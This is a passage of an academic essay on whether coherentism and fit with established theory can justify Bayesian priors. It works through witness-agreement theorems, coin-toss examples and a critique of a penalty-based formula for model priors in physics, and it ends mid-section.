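Subjective Bayesians, who require only probabilistic coherence, conclude that there is no further foundation. Some compare their view to deductive logic, which can show that premises are inconsistent but does not supply them. Eagle, who is sympathetic to allowing many priors, suggests that scientists often acquire similar standards of evidence through training and habit. Critics object that someone who had gone to a different graduate school might then have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same data. Eagle replies that there is no neutral position from which to judge all standards, so people can only rely on the ones they have. That may be true, but it leaves two scientists with different priors no way to argue about which is better.

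Subjective Bayesians can still object to fitting a prior to the data. Someone who would put all the prior weight on 0.7 after seeing 14 heads, and on 0.3 after seeing 6, does not have one coherent prior, because the marginal likelihoods this policy gives the possible results add up to more than 1. Coherence therefore rules out fitting as long as people report the opinions they held independently of the data.

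Formal rules can still provide a common standard. Bernardo expects scientists to compare an analyst's own conclusions with those from a reference prior, and others report results for a range of priors. For the coin, one such range is all the beta priors that are symmetric between heads and tails and give no more weight to extreme values than the Jeffreys prior does. Their Bayes factors for bias run from 0.91 to 1.74, so none of them makes the 20 tosses more than weak evidence. Reporting this range is more informative than choosing one prior and defending it as uniquely neutral. But someone has to choose which priors to include. Adding those that favor heads or tails would widen the range of Bayes factors to between 0.10 and 2.48, and adding every coherent prior would widen it to between 0 and 5.18.

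A written rule ensures that a prior is independent of the outcome only if people choose the rule independently of the outcome too. Suppose someone calculates the results under both the uniform and the Jeffreys priors after 20 tosses and always reports the one that favours bias more. Under either prior, the marginal likelihoods of all possible sequences add up to 1, but under this policy they add up to 1.19. Choosing between respectable rules after seeing the data is therefore a mild form of fitting, even though either rule would have been acceptable if chosen in advance.

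## Can coherentism justify a prior?

Choosing between rules for neutral priors means appealing to other beliefs, such as beliefs about which quantity explains which. Coherentists accept this because they think no prior has to be basic: a prior can get support from the same beliefs it helps to support.

### How beliefs support one another

The usual model comes from C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 imagined several unreliable witnesses independently telling the same story. A single report supports the story only slightly, but agreement makes it much more probable, because people who were lying or guessing would be unlikely to hit on the same story. Lewis called a set of claims congruent if each is more probable given the rest than alone, and he used the idea to explain how memories can be trustworthy. But the events in a novel can fit together perfectly without giving anyone a reason to believe them,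 and Lewis insisted that each memory must have a little credibility to begin with.

Congruence has problems even as a definition. Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) describes a town where all and only the students like parties, all and only the octogenarians watch birds, and very few people are both students and octogenarians. Someone says that a murder suspect is a student, likes parties, is an octogenarian and watches birds. Each claim is certain given the other three, so the set is congruent, but the two halves of the story hardly fit together.

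BonJour's theory of 1985 was more ambitious. It made coherence the source of all justification for beliefs about the world, and measured coherence by five criteria:

- The beliefs must be logically consistent.
- They should be probabilistically consistent, so that the person does not believe something while also believing that it is very improbable.
- Coherence increases with the number and strength of the inferential connections between beliefs.
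- It decreases if the system splits into parts with few connections between them.
- It decreases if the system contains unexplained anomalies.

BonJour did not say how to combine the criteria when they conflict. The second criterion also seems too strict. *BonJourian Coherentism* objects that improbable truths are common, such as the exact number of blades of grass in a garden. Anyone who has recorded 20 coin tosses rightly believes both that a particular sequence came up and that it was very improbable.

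In Keith Lehrer's version of coherentism, a person is justified in a belief if the other things they accept allow them to meet every objection to it. Someone who claims to see a tree, for example, might have to meet the objection that they are hallucinating. Scientists defend priors in a similar way. But if both sides can answer their critics, as in the dispute over neutrino masses, Lehrer's test does not favour either prior.

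All these theories seem to allow arguing in a circle. If A supports B, B supports C and C supports A, each belief apparently needs to be justified before it can justify the next. BonJour replied that this assumes justification passes along a line from one belief to another. In his view, justification belongs first to the whole system, and a belief is justified because it is part of it. Van Cleve, in *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, adds that coherentists have in mind a large web in which many beliefs support each one, not a loop of three.

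This answers the objection about circles, but belonging to a coherent system cannot be enough to justify a prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a belief might be the one misfit in an otherwise very coherent system. Adding an arbitrary measure to an excellent cosmological theory does not justify the measure, because it has to contribute to the coherence of the whole.

### Isolation and rival systems

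Coherentism faces two old objections. The isolation objection is that a coherent system might have no contact with reality, and the alternative-systems objection is that there could be many equally coherent systems that contradict one another. The second is more pressing for someone choosing a prior, because rival measures can fit a theory and the observations equally well.

Most coherentists reply by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. BonJour required a coherent system to include laws implying that many "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs are reliable. These beliefs arise without inference, as when someone looks up and believes that it is raining. Paul Thagard, whose theory measures coherence mainly by how well hypotheses explain things, gives observation reports some acceptability of their own.

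The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers often classify such theories as weak foundationalism. On this view, coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have some support, but cannot justify beliefs that have none. Requiring this initial support makes it harder for a system of beliefs to lose contact with reality, but does little to justify priors. Observations of coins may favour one prior for the next coin over another, but only with the help of an earlier prior.

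BonJour also thought that a coherentist must show that coherent beliefs are likely to be true. *BonJourian Coherentism* sets out his argument that if a system of beliefs stays coherent for a long time as new observations come in, the best explanation is that it roughly corresponds to reality. A demon could also keep someone's false beliefs coherent, but BonJour argued that this is less probable a priori than correspondence, which he admitted is itself "highly unlikely" a priori.

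This argument needs a prior. If lasting coherence is equally probable under the demon and correspondence hypotheses, observing it leaves the odds between them unchanged, so any preference for correspondence must come from the prior.

In 1985, BonJour defended coherentism about empirical beliefs, but he was already a foundationalist about a priori knowledge. So one of the best-known coherence theories assumed that a prior could be justified by something other than coherence. BonJour later gave up coherentism about empirical beliefs. The Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour* quotes him describing "radical changes" in his views on empirical reasons, while his position on a priori reasons stayed essentially the same.

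### Why obeying the axioms is not enough

When Bayesians require credences to be coherent, they mean only that credences must obey the probability axioms, so this requirement doesn't make them coherentists. A common argument for it is that anyone who breaks the axioms can be led to accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

*Bayesian Coherentism and Warrant* gives the example of a football fan with a credence of 0.67 that the Lions will win the Super Bowl and 0.5 that the Giants will. The fan considers $66.67 a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if the Lions win, and $50 for a similar bet on the Giants. Buying both bets costs $116.67, but at most one can pay out. These credences violate the probability axioms because credences in mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 1.

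The probability axioms do not require one belief to support another in any sensible way. Suppose that 99 out of 100 Frisian lifeguards can swim and that Feike is a Frisian lifeguard. These facts are excellent evidence that Feike can swim, but someone could obey every axiom and still have a credence of only 0.1 in that conclusion given those facts. People can also have knowledge without obeying the axioms perfectly. For example, the logician Gottlob Frege presumably knew where he lived even while his theory of sets contained a contradiction.

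The person who expects a coin to favour heads and the person who expects it to favour tails both also obey the axioms, although their priors are incompatible and lead them to opposite conclusions from the same 14 heads.

A coherentist might therefore want a measure of how strongly claims support each other. One well-known measure comes from Tomoji Shogenji:

$$C(A,B)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

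A value above 1 means that each claim makes the other more probable. With a uniform prior over θ, a coin's chance of heads, the measure for "the first toss is heads" and "the second toss is heads" is 4/3, so the claims support each other. For someone certain that the coin is fair, the measure is 1, so neither claim affects the other's probability. If someone draws two balls without replacement from a bag of five black and five white, the measure for "the first is black" and "the second is black" is 0.89, so each claim makes the other less probable.

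Whether, and how much, two claims cohere thus depends on the prior, so someone who uses this measure to choose a prior must already have one. Other probabilistic measures have the same limitation. Olsson discusses one that divides the probability that both claims are true by the probability that at least one is. It gives two identical reports a value of 1 however specific they are, while Shogenji's gives identical reports a higher value if they are specific than if they are vague. But both measures take the probabilities of the claims as given.

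### Two witnesses and ten suspects

Perhaps coherence could at least create support where there was none. BonJour thought that Lewis's example of the witnesses showed this. He argued that if enough witnesses agree independently, "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required".

Suppose that one of ten people committed a crime and that each is equally likely to be guilty. The probability that Smith did it is 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that the reports of two witnesses are conditionally independent, meaning that for anyone who already knew whether Smith was guilty, hearing one witness name Smith would not change the probability that the other would.

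Suppose the initial odds are 1 to 9 and each report separately triples them. One report raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.25, a second raises it to 0.5, and a third would raise it to 0.75. Lewis had this kind of case in mind, where each report is weak but has some weight of its own.

Now suppose that neither report has any weight alone. Each witness is then just as likely to name Smith if Smith is innocent as if Smith is guilty. Let E₁ and E₂ be the two reports and G the claim that Smith is guilty. Because the reports are conditionally independent,

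$$\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid G)}{P(E_1,E_2\mid\neg G)}=\frac{P(E_1\mid G)}{P(E_1\mid\neg G)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid G)}{P(E_2\mid\neg G)}=1\times1$$

Two agreeing reports therefore leave the probability at 0.1. Roche points out in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* that twenty would do the same. Huemer gave a proof of this kind in 1997, and Olsson proved a more general version. This point is the core of the impossibility results, a group of theorems that many philosophers take to refute pure coherentism.

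The result seems wrong at first because twenty people would be very unlikely to name the same suspect by chance. Roche reports Shogenji and Olsson's explanation that we tend to assume an unknown witness is as likely to be a truth-teller as a liar. But with ten suspects, a liar has nine false names to choose from, so a witness's report leaves the probability of the named suspect's guilt unchanged only if the witness is nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. If the two were equally likely, a single report would raise that probability from 0.1 to 0.5.

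Roche also argues that by a witness with no credibility, BonJour may instead have meant one whose report is no more likely to be true than false. On this reading, BonJour was right. In the example where each report triples the odds, a single report naming Smith is three times as likely to be false as true, but two such reports are as likely to be true as false.

More possible answers make agreement more impressive. Van Cleve uses a formula of Huemer's for two independent witnesses who are each right with probability p, when there are n equally likely answers:

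$$P(\text{the shared answer is true})=\frac{(n-1)p^2}{(n-1)p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

Suppose two people who are each right 30 per cent of the time agree on the last digit of a number plate. The probability that they are right is 0.62. With a hundred possible answers instead of ten, it would be 0.95 (van Cleve prints 0.86, which is the figure for people who are right 20 per cent of the time). But if each person is right only as often as someone guessing at random among n answers, their agreement leaves the probability at 1/n.

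Roche's second reply is that coherentists can accept that individual beliefs have some credibility. In BonJour's example, Norman is a reliable clairvoyant who believes that the President is in New York. His having this belief makes it more probable that the President is there, but coherentists still consider the belief unjustified because Norman has no reason for it. They hold that a belief needs support from other beliefs to be justified, but they can accept that a belief without such support can be a sign of the truth.

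That is a good defence of coherentism as a theory of justified belief, but it does not help a Bayesian looking for a prior, because the probability that someone's belief is a sign of the truth also depends on a prior.

### Witnesses who are right or wrong together

Agreement between witnesses can create support if we drop the assumption that their reports are conditionally independent. Suppose there is a probability of 0.1 that both witnesses are always right. Otherwise both are always wrong, and each independently picks one of the nine innocent people.

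If Smith is guilty, the first witness names him with probability 0.1. If he is innocent, the witness names him only if the witnesses are wrong and happen to pick him, which also has a probability of 0.9 × 1/9, or 0.1. One report therefore leaves the probability of guilt at 0.1. But both witnesses name him with probability 0.1 if he is guilty, and with probability 0.9 × 1/81, or about 0.011, if he is innocent. Two agreeing reports therefore multiply the odds of guilt by nine and raise its probability to 0.5.

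The first report matters, although it leaves the probability of Smith's guilt at 0.1. After that report, there is a 0.2 probability that the second witness will also name Smith, which would raise the probability of his guilt to 0.5. There is a 0.8 probability that the second witness will name somebody else, which would show that both witnesses are always wrong and that Smith is therefore innocent. The average of 0.5 and 0, weighted by the probabilities of the two outcomes, is 0.1.

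The gain depends on how probable it was beforehand that the witnesses are reliable:

| Prior probability that all the witnesses are always right | Smith's guilt after one report | After two agreeing reports | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The result also depends on whether the witnesses share their reliability. If each is separately right with probability 0.1, the reports are conditionally independent again and two of them leave the probability at 0.1. Someone who considers shared and separate reliability equally likely should end at 0.37. Coherence then raises the probability when neither report could do so alone, but only because of a prior about how the witnesses are connected.

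Huemer came to defend a position like this, which he called weak Bayesian coherentism. It holds that two sources can jointly raise the probability of what they report even if neither has any credibility alone. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he explains that he had assumed conditional independence to exclude cases where one witness copies the other, but that a weaker condition is enough. Given that the first witness names Smith, the second must be more likely to name him if he is guilty than if he is innocent. In the example, those probabilities are 1 and 1/9.

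Huemer then noticed that if each report has no weight alone but two together support a claim, the claim must also become more probable when neither witness asserts it. In Smith's case, the probability of his guilt rises from 0.1 to 0.11 if neither witness names him. This result is reasonable here, although Huemer thinks coherentists would not want it. The witnesses will usually have named two different people, which shows that they are always wrong and so clears both people. Smith is then one of only eight remaining suspects.

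To avoid this consequence, Huemer suggests defining a report with no weight as one that leaves the probability unchanged if the other witness does *not* back it up. This definition is consistent with the axioms, but it concedes the individual credibility that Lewis required. Someone who has heard only the first witness knows that the second may or may not agree. Agreement would raise the probability of guilt, and its absence would leave the probability where it was before the first report. The first report must therefore already have raised the probability a little.

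Huemer concludes that probability theory alone does not refute coherentism, though he still finds it implausible. There are other ways around the theorems. For instance, *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) shows that they do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details.

 

If two people who name Smith also both say that he dropped a green umbrella, the match is hard to explain unless they saw the same thing.

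### Can agreement change what a report is worth?

Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, accepts the theorems but disputes what philosophers conclude from them. In his example, he saw a curious shadow in his son's room one night and ignored it. A day later the boy, who was about two, said something like "snake", and Poston took it for play. A few days after that, his six-year-old daughter said "Oh, it's a snake". She often pretended to see animals, so her remark would have meant nothing by itself. But the three events seemed to fit together, and when Poston searched the room he found a snake.

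In Poston's view, seeing that the events fitted together changed what each was worth as evidence. He had treated them as noise, but on his new credences even one of them supported the presence of a snake. The theorems require each report to carry some weight in a person's final credences, but the reports need not have changed the person's credences one at a time.

Poston compares this to taking it for granted that a coin is fair and then seeing 723 heads in 1,000 tosses. Someone with a credence of 1 in fairness can never learn otherwise by conditionalizing. Poston suggests such a person should go back to their "ur-priors", credences that represent their basic standards of evidence, and update from those.

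This is a believable account of how people change their minds, but it does not show that coherence can supply a prior. The ur-priors must already give some credence to the coin's being biased or the children's being reliable. Someone who held those credences all along would not have needed to revise anything. With a uniform prior over θ, 723 heads in 1,000 tosses favour bias by more than 10⁴⁰ to 1, so even a one-in-a-million initial credence in bias would become near certainty.

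Someone who revises their ur-priors after seeing a result also risks fitting them to that result. If a different result would have led them to adopt different ur-priors, the agreement they found may come from their own choice.

Poston also offers a model that needs no revision. It adds a separate claim, C, that the evidence is coherent. A report without C carries no weight, but two reports together with C do. A computer search found credences that meet these conditions and avoid Huemer's odd consequence. However, the model allows C to be true even when neither report occurs, and when Poston tried to exclude such cases, the search found no solution. If C followed from what the witnesses said, learning it would add nothing to their reports. At least one report would then need some weight of its own, as in Huemer's original theorem.

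### More coherent but less probable

Other impossibility results concern degrees of coherence. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal. This holds even when the reports are conditionally independent and each has some credibility. Bovens and Hartmann found two sets of three claims, one of which is more likely to be true if the sources are fairly unreliable, and the other if the sources are more reliable. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less likely to be true at some level of reliability.

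Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 using two witnesses who say the same thing. Suppose each witness is independently either perfectly reliable or guessing. By Shogenji's measure, two reports naming the same person have a coherence of 10 when there are ten suspects and 2 when there are two. If each witness has a 0.1 probability of being reliable, the person they name is guilty with probability 0.33 when there are ten suspects and 0.60 when there are two, so the more coherent reports are less likely to be true. If each witness has a 0.8 probability of being reliable, the figures are 0.995 and 0.988, and the order is reversed.

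Huemer objects that this kind of comparison does not hold everything else equal, because the claims have different prior probabilities. If those probabilities must also match, the proofs no longer work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that holding more and more factors fixed may eventually make the link between coherence and truth trivial. It also cites computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which more coherent sets were usually, though not always, more probable.

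Coherence may be more useful as a warning. People often have good reason to look for a mistake when their beliefs stop fitting together, even if they cannot say which belief is wrong. In *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, Trpin and Justin study simulated agents who treat a drop in coherence as a warning of this kind. Such a warning could lead a scientist to reconsider a prior, but the scientist would still have to decide what to replace it with.

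These results limit how far coherence can settle a dispute between cosmologists who use different measures. One cosmologist's beliefs can be more coherent than another's without being more likely to be true, because their probability also depends on how reliable the sources are and how probable the claims were beforehand.

### Supplying a prior or strengthening one

Van Cleve gives an example of why it is hard to start from coherence alone. Someone remembers seeing a skunk last night, remembers smelling one, and now finds the dustbin knocked over and rubbish everywhere. These beliefs support one another because skunks smell and raid bins. But the person learned those generalisations partly from memory, so memory must have some authority before coherence can add to it. Van Cleve concludes that individual memories must be able to give knowledge on their own, unless facts the person is unaware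 of can contribute to the justification. For a Bayesian, the generalisations about skunks would be part of the prior.

Coherence can still strengthen the case for a prior that already has some support. Suppose someone is choosing among ten priors that seem equally reasonable, and two independent arguments favour the same one. If each argument triples the odds that this prior is the best choice, the probability that it is the best rises from 0.1 to 0.5, as the probability of Smith's guilt did.

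Agreement between arguments for a prior supports it only if the arguments are independent. Spreading credence evenly over the possible values of θ, a coin's chance of heads, leads to the same prior as spreading it evenly over the possible numbers of heads. But these are two descriptions of one assumption, so their agreement adds no support. Huemer makes the same point about a witness who says the same thing twice.

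Judgements about particular cases are more promising. Before any tosses, someone might believe that coins from a certain mint are usually close to fair, that 14 heads in 20 would be weak evidence of bias, and that 700 in 1,000 would be decisive. The bell-shaped prior centred on ½, with a standard deviation of 0.05, fits all three judgements. A prior on which every biased coin has a 0.7 chance of heads conflicts with the first. Together, the three judgements therefore support the bell-shaped prior better than any one would alone. But the judgements must already deserve some trust, and someone with different judgements could find an equally good fit with another prior.

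Judgements made before the tosses cannot be fitted to them, but if fit with the observed tosses also counts towards coherence, the most coherent prior may be one fitted to them. Suppose the fair-coin and bias models start with equal probability. With the uniform prior, Shogenji's measure of the coherence between "the coin is biased" and the observed sequence is 1.13. If the bias model instead puts all its weight on a 0.7 chance of heads, the measure rises to 1.68. If we replace the bias model with the hypothesis that this exact sequence was bound to happen, the measure for that hypothesis is 2.00. If this kind of coherence were enough to justify a prior, the prior that includes this last hypothesis would be better justified than either of the others.

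A holist can reply that the person's other beliefs matter too. Someone who knows they would have chosen 0.3 after six heads also knows that a good fit was guaranteed, and so has a reason to discount it. This reply is sound, but it works only for people who have such beliefs and give them weight. A believer in fate could have an equally coherent system without them. Sahlén's complaint that coherentism can support almost anything is therefore fair when coherence is the only requirement. It is less fair to theories that give some beliefs independent weight, though those theories are partly foundationalist.

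### A defence of circular reasoning

The forum post *Circular Reasoning* defends circular justification more directly. It points out that an argument from a claim to itself is logically valid, since the conclusion cannot be false if the premise is true. Such an argument will not persuade anyone who doubts the claim, but the post distinguishes persuading others from examining one's own beliefs.

The post gives the example of Bob, who believes in God because of the Bible and believes the Bible because God inspired it. It suggests that our credence in Bob's beliefs should rise slightly because his circular reasoning passed a test it could have failed. If the Bible had said that its author was an evil deceiver, the reasoning would have broken down.

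How much passing a coherence test should raise someone's credence in a worldview depends on how easily false worldviews pass the same test. Suppose someone initially gives a worldview a credence of 0.1, a true worldview is certain to pass, and nine out of ten false ones would pass too. Passing then raises the credence only to 0.11. Repeating the test adds nothing, because the person already knows that the worldview is coherent.

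The post accepts that coherence can rule out some systems of belief without identifying a single correct one. It adopts a form of foundherentism in which some beliefs are more foundational than others but even those remain open to question. It also warns that circular reasoning can count evidence twice. The computer scientist Judea Pearl compared some probability calculations to people counting themselves by passing a message along, with each person adding one. If the message travels in a loop, they can count themselves repeatedly.

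Someone who uses the posterior from 20 tosses as the prior for those same tosses counts the evidence twice. A cosmologist who checks that a measure, a theory and the observations are consistent with one another is not making this mistake, and passing the check provides some support if the three could have conflicted. But if the cosmologist would have kept changing the measure until they agreed, a false theory would have been as certain to pass as a true one, so passing should leave a credence of 0.1 in the theory unchanged.

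## Can fit with established theory justify a prior?

A physicist might object that some coherent systems deserve more trust than others. Conservation of energy has survived tests in every branch of physics, so a model that fits with it seems more likely to be true than one that fits only with its author's other opinions. Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues (2026), in *The Coherence Principle*, express this idea as a formula for model priors. They belong to the group that defended the logarithmic prior for neutrino masses, and the dispute over the mass ordering prompted their proposal.

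### A price for each broken rule

The method starts from an established theory T and a list of structural rules that experiments have repeatedly confirmed, such as symmetries, conservation laws and limits on how fast influences can travel. Jimenez and colleagues call this list the theory's "grammar". A new model M pays a cost for each rule it breaks without good reason:

$$C(M\mid T)=\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i(M,T),\qquad P(M\mid T)\propto e^{-\alpha C(M\mid T)}$$

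Here δᵢ is 1 if the model breaks rule i without independent motivation, and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ can be larger for better-tested rules, but in the simplest version every weight is 1. C is the total penalty, and α determines how much each unit of penalty lowers the prior. If α is 0, all models have equal prior probability. As α grows without limit, the prior probability of rule-breaking models approaches 0. Jimenez and colleagues use α = 1, so each violation multiplies a model's unnormalized prior by 1/e, or about 0.37. They chose an exponential so that the effects of separate violations multiply.

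The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the most specific well-tested theory that bears on the question.
2. List its rules, with any weights, before assessing any model.
3. Decide which rules each model breaks, and whether it has an independent reason for breaking them. The reason can be empirical or theoretical, but not aesthetic.
4. Add up each model's costs.
5. Convert the costs into priors, using one fixed value of α.
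6. Combine the priors with the Bayes factor, then vary α, the weights and the list of rules, and report the range of results.

Jimenez and colleagues' simplest example is about how neutrinos get their masses. In the first model, a single mechanism gives mass to all three families of neutrino, while in the second, different families get their masses from unrelated mechanisms. The Standard Model, the established theory of particles, treats the three families alike, so the second model breaks one rule and the prior odds are 2.72 to 1 in favour of the first. They multiply these odds by a Bayes factor of 1.5 from oscillation experiments and get posterior odds of 4.08 to 1.

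They say this raises the evidence from "anecdotal" to "positive" on Jeffreys' scale. But that scale grades Bayes factors, and the Bayes factor is still 1.5. Most of the 4.08 comes from the prior, so describing that figure as the strength of the evidence would be misleading.

The result also depends on how one counts models. The paper gives no penalty to any of three versions of the seesaw, a leading proposal for a single mechanism. If each version counts as a separate model, the prior odds for a single mechanism rise from 2.72:1 to 8.2:1. The method gives equal priors to models with equal penalties, so it contains the principle of indifference and has the same problem, that the priors depend on how the possibilities are divided.

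Jimenez and colleagues stress that their method sets only model priors. Parameter priors must come from elsewhere, such as a rule for reference priors. This is a serious limitation, because the dispute over the mass ordering was about a parameter prior. Both orderings satisfy all the rules they list for the Standard Model, so the method cannot settle the dispute that prompted it. The method has the same limitation for measures over the universe's initial conditions. Even if cosmologists made each measure part of a theory, as Page proposed, the rival theories would get equal priors unless one broke a tested rule.

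### Tests on past disputes

Jimenez and colleagues try the method on four episodes in the history of physics. For each episode, they allow only rules that experiments had confirmed before it took place.

Jimenez and colleagues first compare Einstein's general relativity with Newton's theory of gravity. Under the rules of 1900, which include absolute time and instantaneous action at a distance, general relativity breaks four rules. Its weight is e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, compared with 1 for Newton's theory. By 1915, special relativity had replaced those rules with new ones, including a maximum speed for any signal. Under the new rules, Newton's theory breaks at least two and general relativity breaks none, so the prior odds are about 7 to 1 for Einstein. They point out that a method that merely protected the dominant theory could not have shifted the odds away from Newton's.

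The second case is from 1930, when some of the energy released in radioactive beta decay seemed to be missing. Niels Bohr suggested that energy was conserved only on average, and Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle, later named the neutrino, carried the missing energy away. Bohr's proposal violated conservation of energy, momentum and angular momentum, so the prior odds were e³, or about 20 to 1, in favor of Pauli's. Physicists could not yet decide between the proposals from the data, and they did not detect the neutrino directly until 1956.

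In the third test, the method at first favours the wrong answer. In the 1950s, physicists assumed that the laws of nature conserve parity, which roughly means that they work the same way in a mirror. Two apparent particles had the same mass and lifetime but decayed into states of opposite parity. Either they were different particles, or they were one particle and parity was not conserved. With parity conservation on the list, the method favours different particles by 2.7 to 1. In 1957 an experiment by Chien-Shiung Wu and collaborators showed that the weak interaction, which causes such decays, violates parity.

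Jimenez and colleagues attribute the problem to the list of interactions that the parity rule was assumed to cover. In 1956, Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had tested parity in the weak interaction. If the rule covers only the interactions in which experimenters had tested it, violating it elsewhere does not lower a theory's prior probability, and parity conservation and parity violation in the weak interaction start out equally probable.

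In the fourth case, only the prior can favor one theory over the other. Around 1905, Hendrik Lorentz's theory made the same predictions as special relativity, but it kept the aether, a medium at absolute rest that no experiment could detect. This broke the rule that no state of uniform motion is special, so the prior odds were 2.7 to 1 for special relativity. Physicists did abandon the aether, but this only weakly supports the method. If they rejected the aether mainly because it broke a structural rule, the example only confirms that the formula matches their preferences. Jimenez and colleagues reply that later physics strongly supported the rule, though they leave open whether the original choice was partly conventional.

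The numbers also depend on how finely one divides the rules. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that if only energy conservation counts against Bohr, Pauli's advantage falls from 20 to 2.7. They name three rules that Newton's theory violated in 1915, but count "at least two". Those rules are closely related, since in special relativity the ban on faster-than-light signals goes together with the rejection of absolute simultaneity. Einstein's advantage is 2.7 to 1 if they count as one rule and 20 to 1 if they count as three.

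### Choosing the list with hindsight

Moving from the rules of 1900 to those of 1915 changes the odds between Newton and Einstein by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. Someone who knows which theory won could easily pick the date that makes the method succeed. Jimenez and colleagues accept that the exercise is open to hindsight bias. To guard against it, they date every list, use the most secure theory available at that date, and apply each rule only where experimenters have tested it.

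These requirements are sensible for future disputes, where nobody knows the answer yet, but they are harder to apply to past ones. Lee and Yang made their point before Wu's experiment, so a careful physicist could have narrowed the parity rule in time. But most physicists had not noticed the gap, and a list drawn up in 1955 would probably have included parity without restriction. Some of today's rules may also be too broad. Two physicists could also draw up different lists that are both consistent with experiment, so the objection that there are many coherent systems still has some force.

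The best reply is that the penalty is finite. A factor of 2.7 against parity violation would not have kept physicists from accepting Wu's result. The penalty matters only when the data are weak, though that is also when a physicist would most want help with the prior.

Jimenez and colleagues also apply the method to a current dispute, in which hindsight could play a part. Results from DESI, combined with other data, favour time-varying dark energy over a cosmological constant by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations. In the best fits, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density crosses −1. A single simple field cannot cross −1 without becoming unstable, so they count one violation against models that do this and multiply their odds by 0.37. Models in which the ratio changes but never falls below −1 receive no penalty.

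They published this list after the DESI results, and it has no separate entry banning unstable fields. They read the ban into a broader rule about the form of the equations. However, the theoretical objections they cite date from 2003 to 2005, so they would probably have imposed the same penalty if the data had come out differently. That would make the penalty legitimate by the standard for fitted priors, but this would be easier to check if the list had existed before the results.

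### When the rules and the test share data

Writing the list down early does not guarantee that its support is independent of the data under assessment. For example, Jimenez and colleagues treat the simplest version of inflation, in which a single field drives the expansion, as established theory, so models of that kind incur no penalty by construction. A model with several fields incurs a penalty for one violation if it leaves detectable variations in the mix of matter and radiation from place to place.

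Cosmologists' main evidence against such variations is the radiation left over from the early universe. The Planck satellite's measurements of that radiation also lower the likelihood of the models that predict the variations. If the same measurements both support the rule and test the models, they are counted twice, which partly explains the agreement between the prior and the Bayes factor that Jimenez and colleagues find reassuring. This double counting is close to what Sahlén complained of, and it occurs in his main example.

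A cosmologist could avoid the problem by basing the rules on earlier measurements and using later ones to compare the models, just as the first ten tosses of a coin can set the prior for the next ten. The six steps do not require this separation, and adding it would be a simple improvement.

Exempting violations that have independent motivation can cause the same trouble. In the parity case, Jimenez and colleagues give two reasons for dropping the penalty and treat them as equivalent. One is that nobody had tested parity in the weak interaction, which would have been true however the particles decayed. The other is that the puzzling decays provided the motivation. Those decays were also part of the data that the two hypotheses had to explain.

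Suppose a coin's fairness is an established rule, so that the bias model starts at odds of 1 to 2.72. With a Bayes factor of 1.29, 14 heads in 20 tosses raise its odds to 0.47 to 1. If someone then cites the 14 heads as a reason to waive the penalty, the odds become 1.29 to 1, but this counts the same tosses twice. The paper requires the evidence for an exemption to be independent, and only the first of its two reasons meets that condition.

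A proposed extension gives models a bonus for explaining a rule as well as a penalty for breaking one. General relativity explains why gravity accelerates all bodies equally, which Newton's theory has to assume, so its advantage in 1915 rises from about 7 to 1 to about 20 to 1. A model gets the bonus only if it derives the rule from deeper assumptions, breaks no other rule, and makes further testable predictions. Physicists must also agree that the rule was previously unexplained.

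These conditions limit abuse, but they don't prevent one kind of double-counting. When experimenters find that bodies fall at equal rates, the Bayes factor already favours a theory that requires equal rates, because the Occam factor penalises one that allows different rates. Adding the bonus then counts the same experiments twice, unless the comparison leaves them out.

### What the penalty measures

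The value of α is meant to come from history. If f is the share of settled disputes that the rule-breaking model won, then

$$\alpha\approx-\ln\frac{f}{1-f}$$

Jimenez and colleagues put f between 0.2 and 0.4, which gives an α from about 1.4 down to 0.4. Their choice of α = 1 corresponds to an f of 0.27. They cite three books for this range but do not list the disputes.

A record of how past disputes ended can be a good guide to a prior, even though the outcomes depended on data that came in later. This is because a prior should equal the average of the posteriors a person expects to reach. Suppose someone facing a new dispute knows only that one model breaks a rule, and that such models have won 27 per cent of the time. Before seeing any data, they can reasonably give that model a credence of 0.27. The record is a good guide only if past disputes resemble the new one and the data settled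 them correctly.

Both conditions are doubtful. If physicists settled some disputes partly by their preference for established rules, as they may have done with the aether, f partly measures that preference. The settled disputes may also be unrepresentative, because few people test a rule-breaking proposal that has nothing else in its favour.

Classifying the cases raises a further problem. In discussing calibration, Jimenez and colleagues count parity as a win for the rule-breaking model, but on their corrected list that model broke no rule. If physicists respond to every such win by shortening the list, f will fall towards zero and the penalty will grow without limit. Lowering f from 0.27 to 0.1 raises the penalty for one violation from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 9. The formula also assumes one violation per dispute. If the rule-breaking models typically committed two, an f of 0.27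 would make α about 0.5, and the penalty for a single violation would be a factor of only 1.65.

As a safeguard, the authors report results for a range of values. In the neutrino example, their range for f gives posterior odds between 2.25 and 6 to 1, which makes the uncertainty visible. The low end is below the threshold for "positive" evidence, about 3 to 1, so the claim to have passed that threshold would fail there even if the scale did apply to posterior odds.

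### Rules that the data can raise or lower

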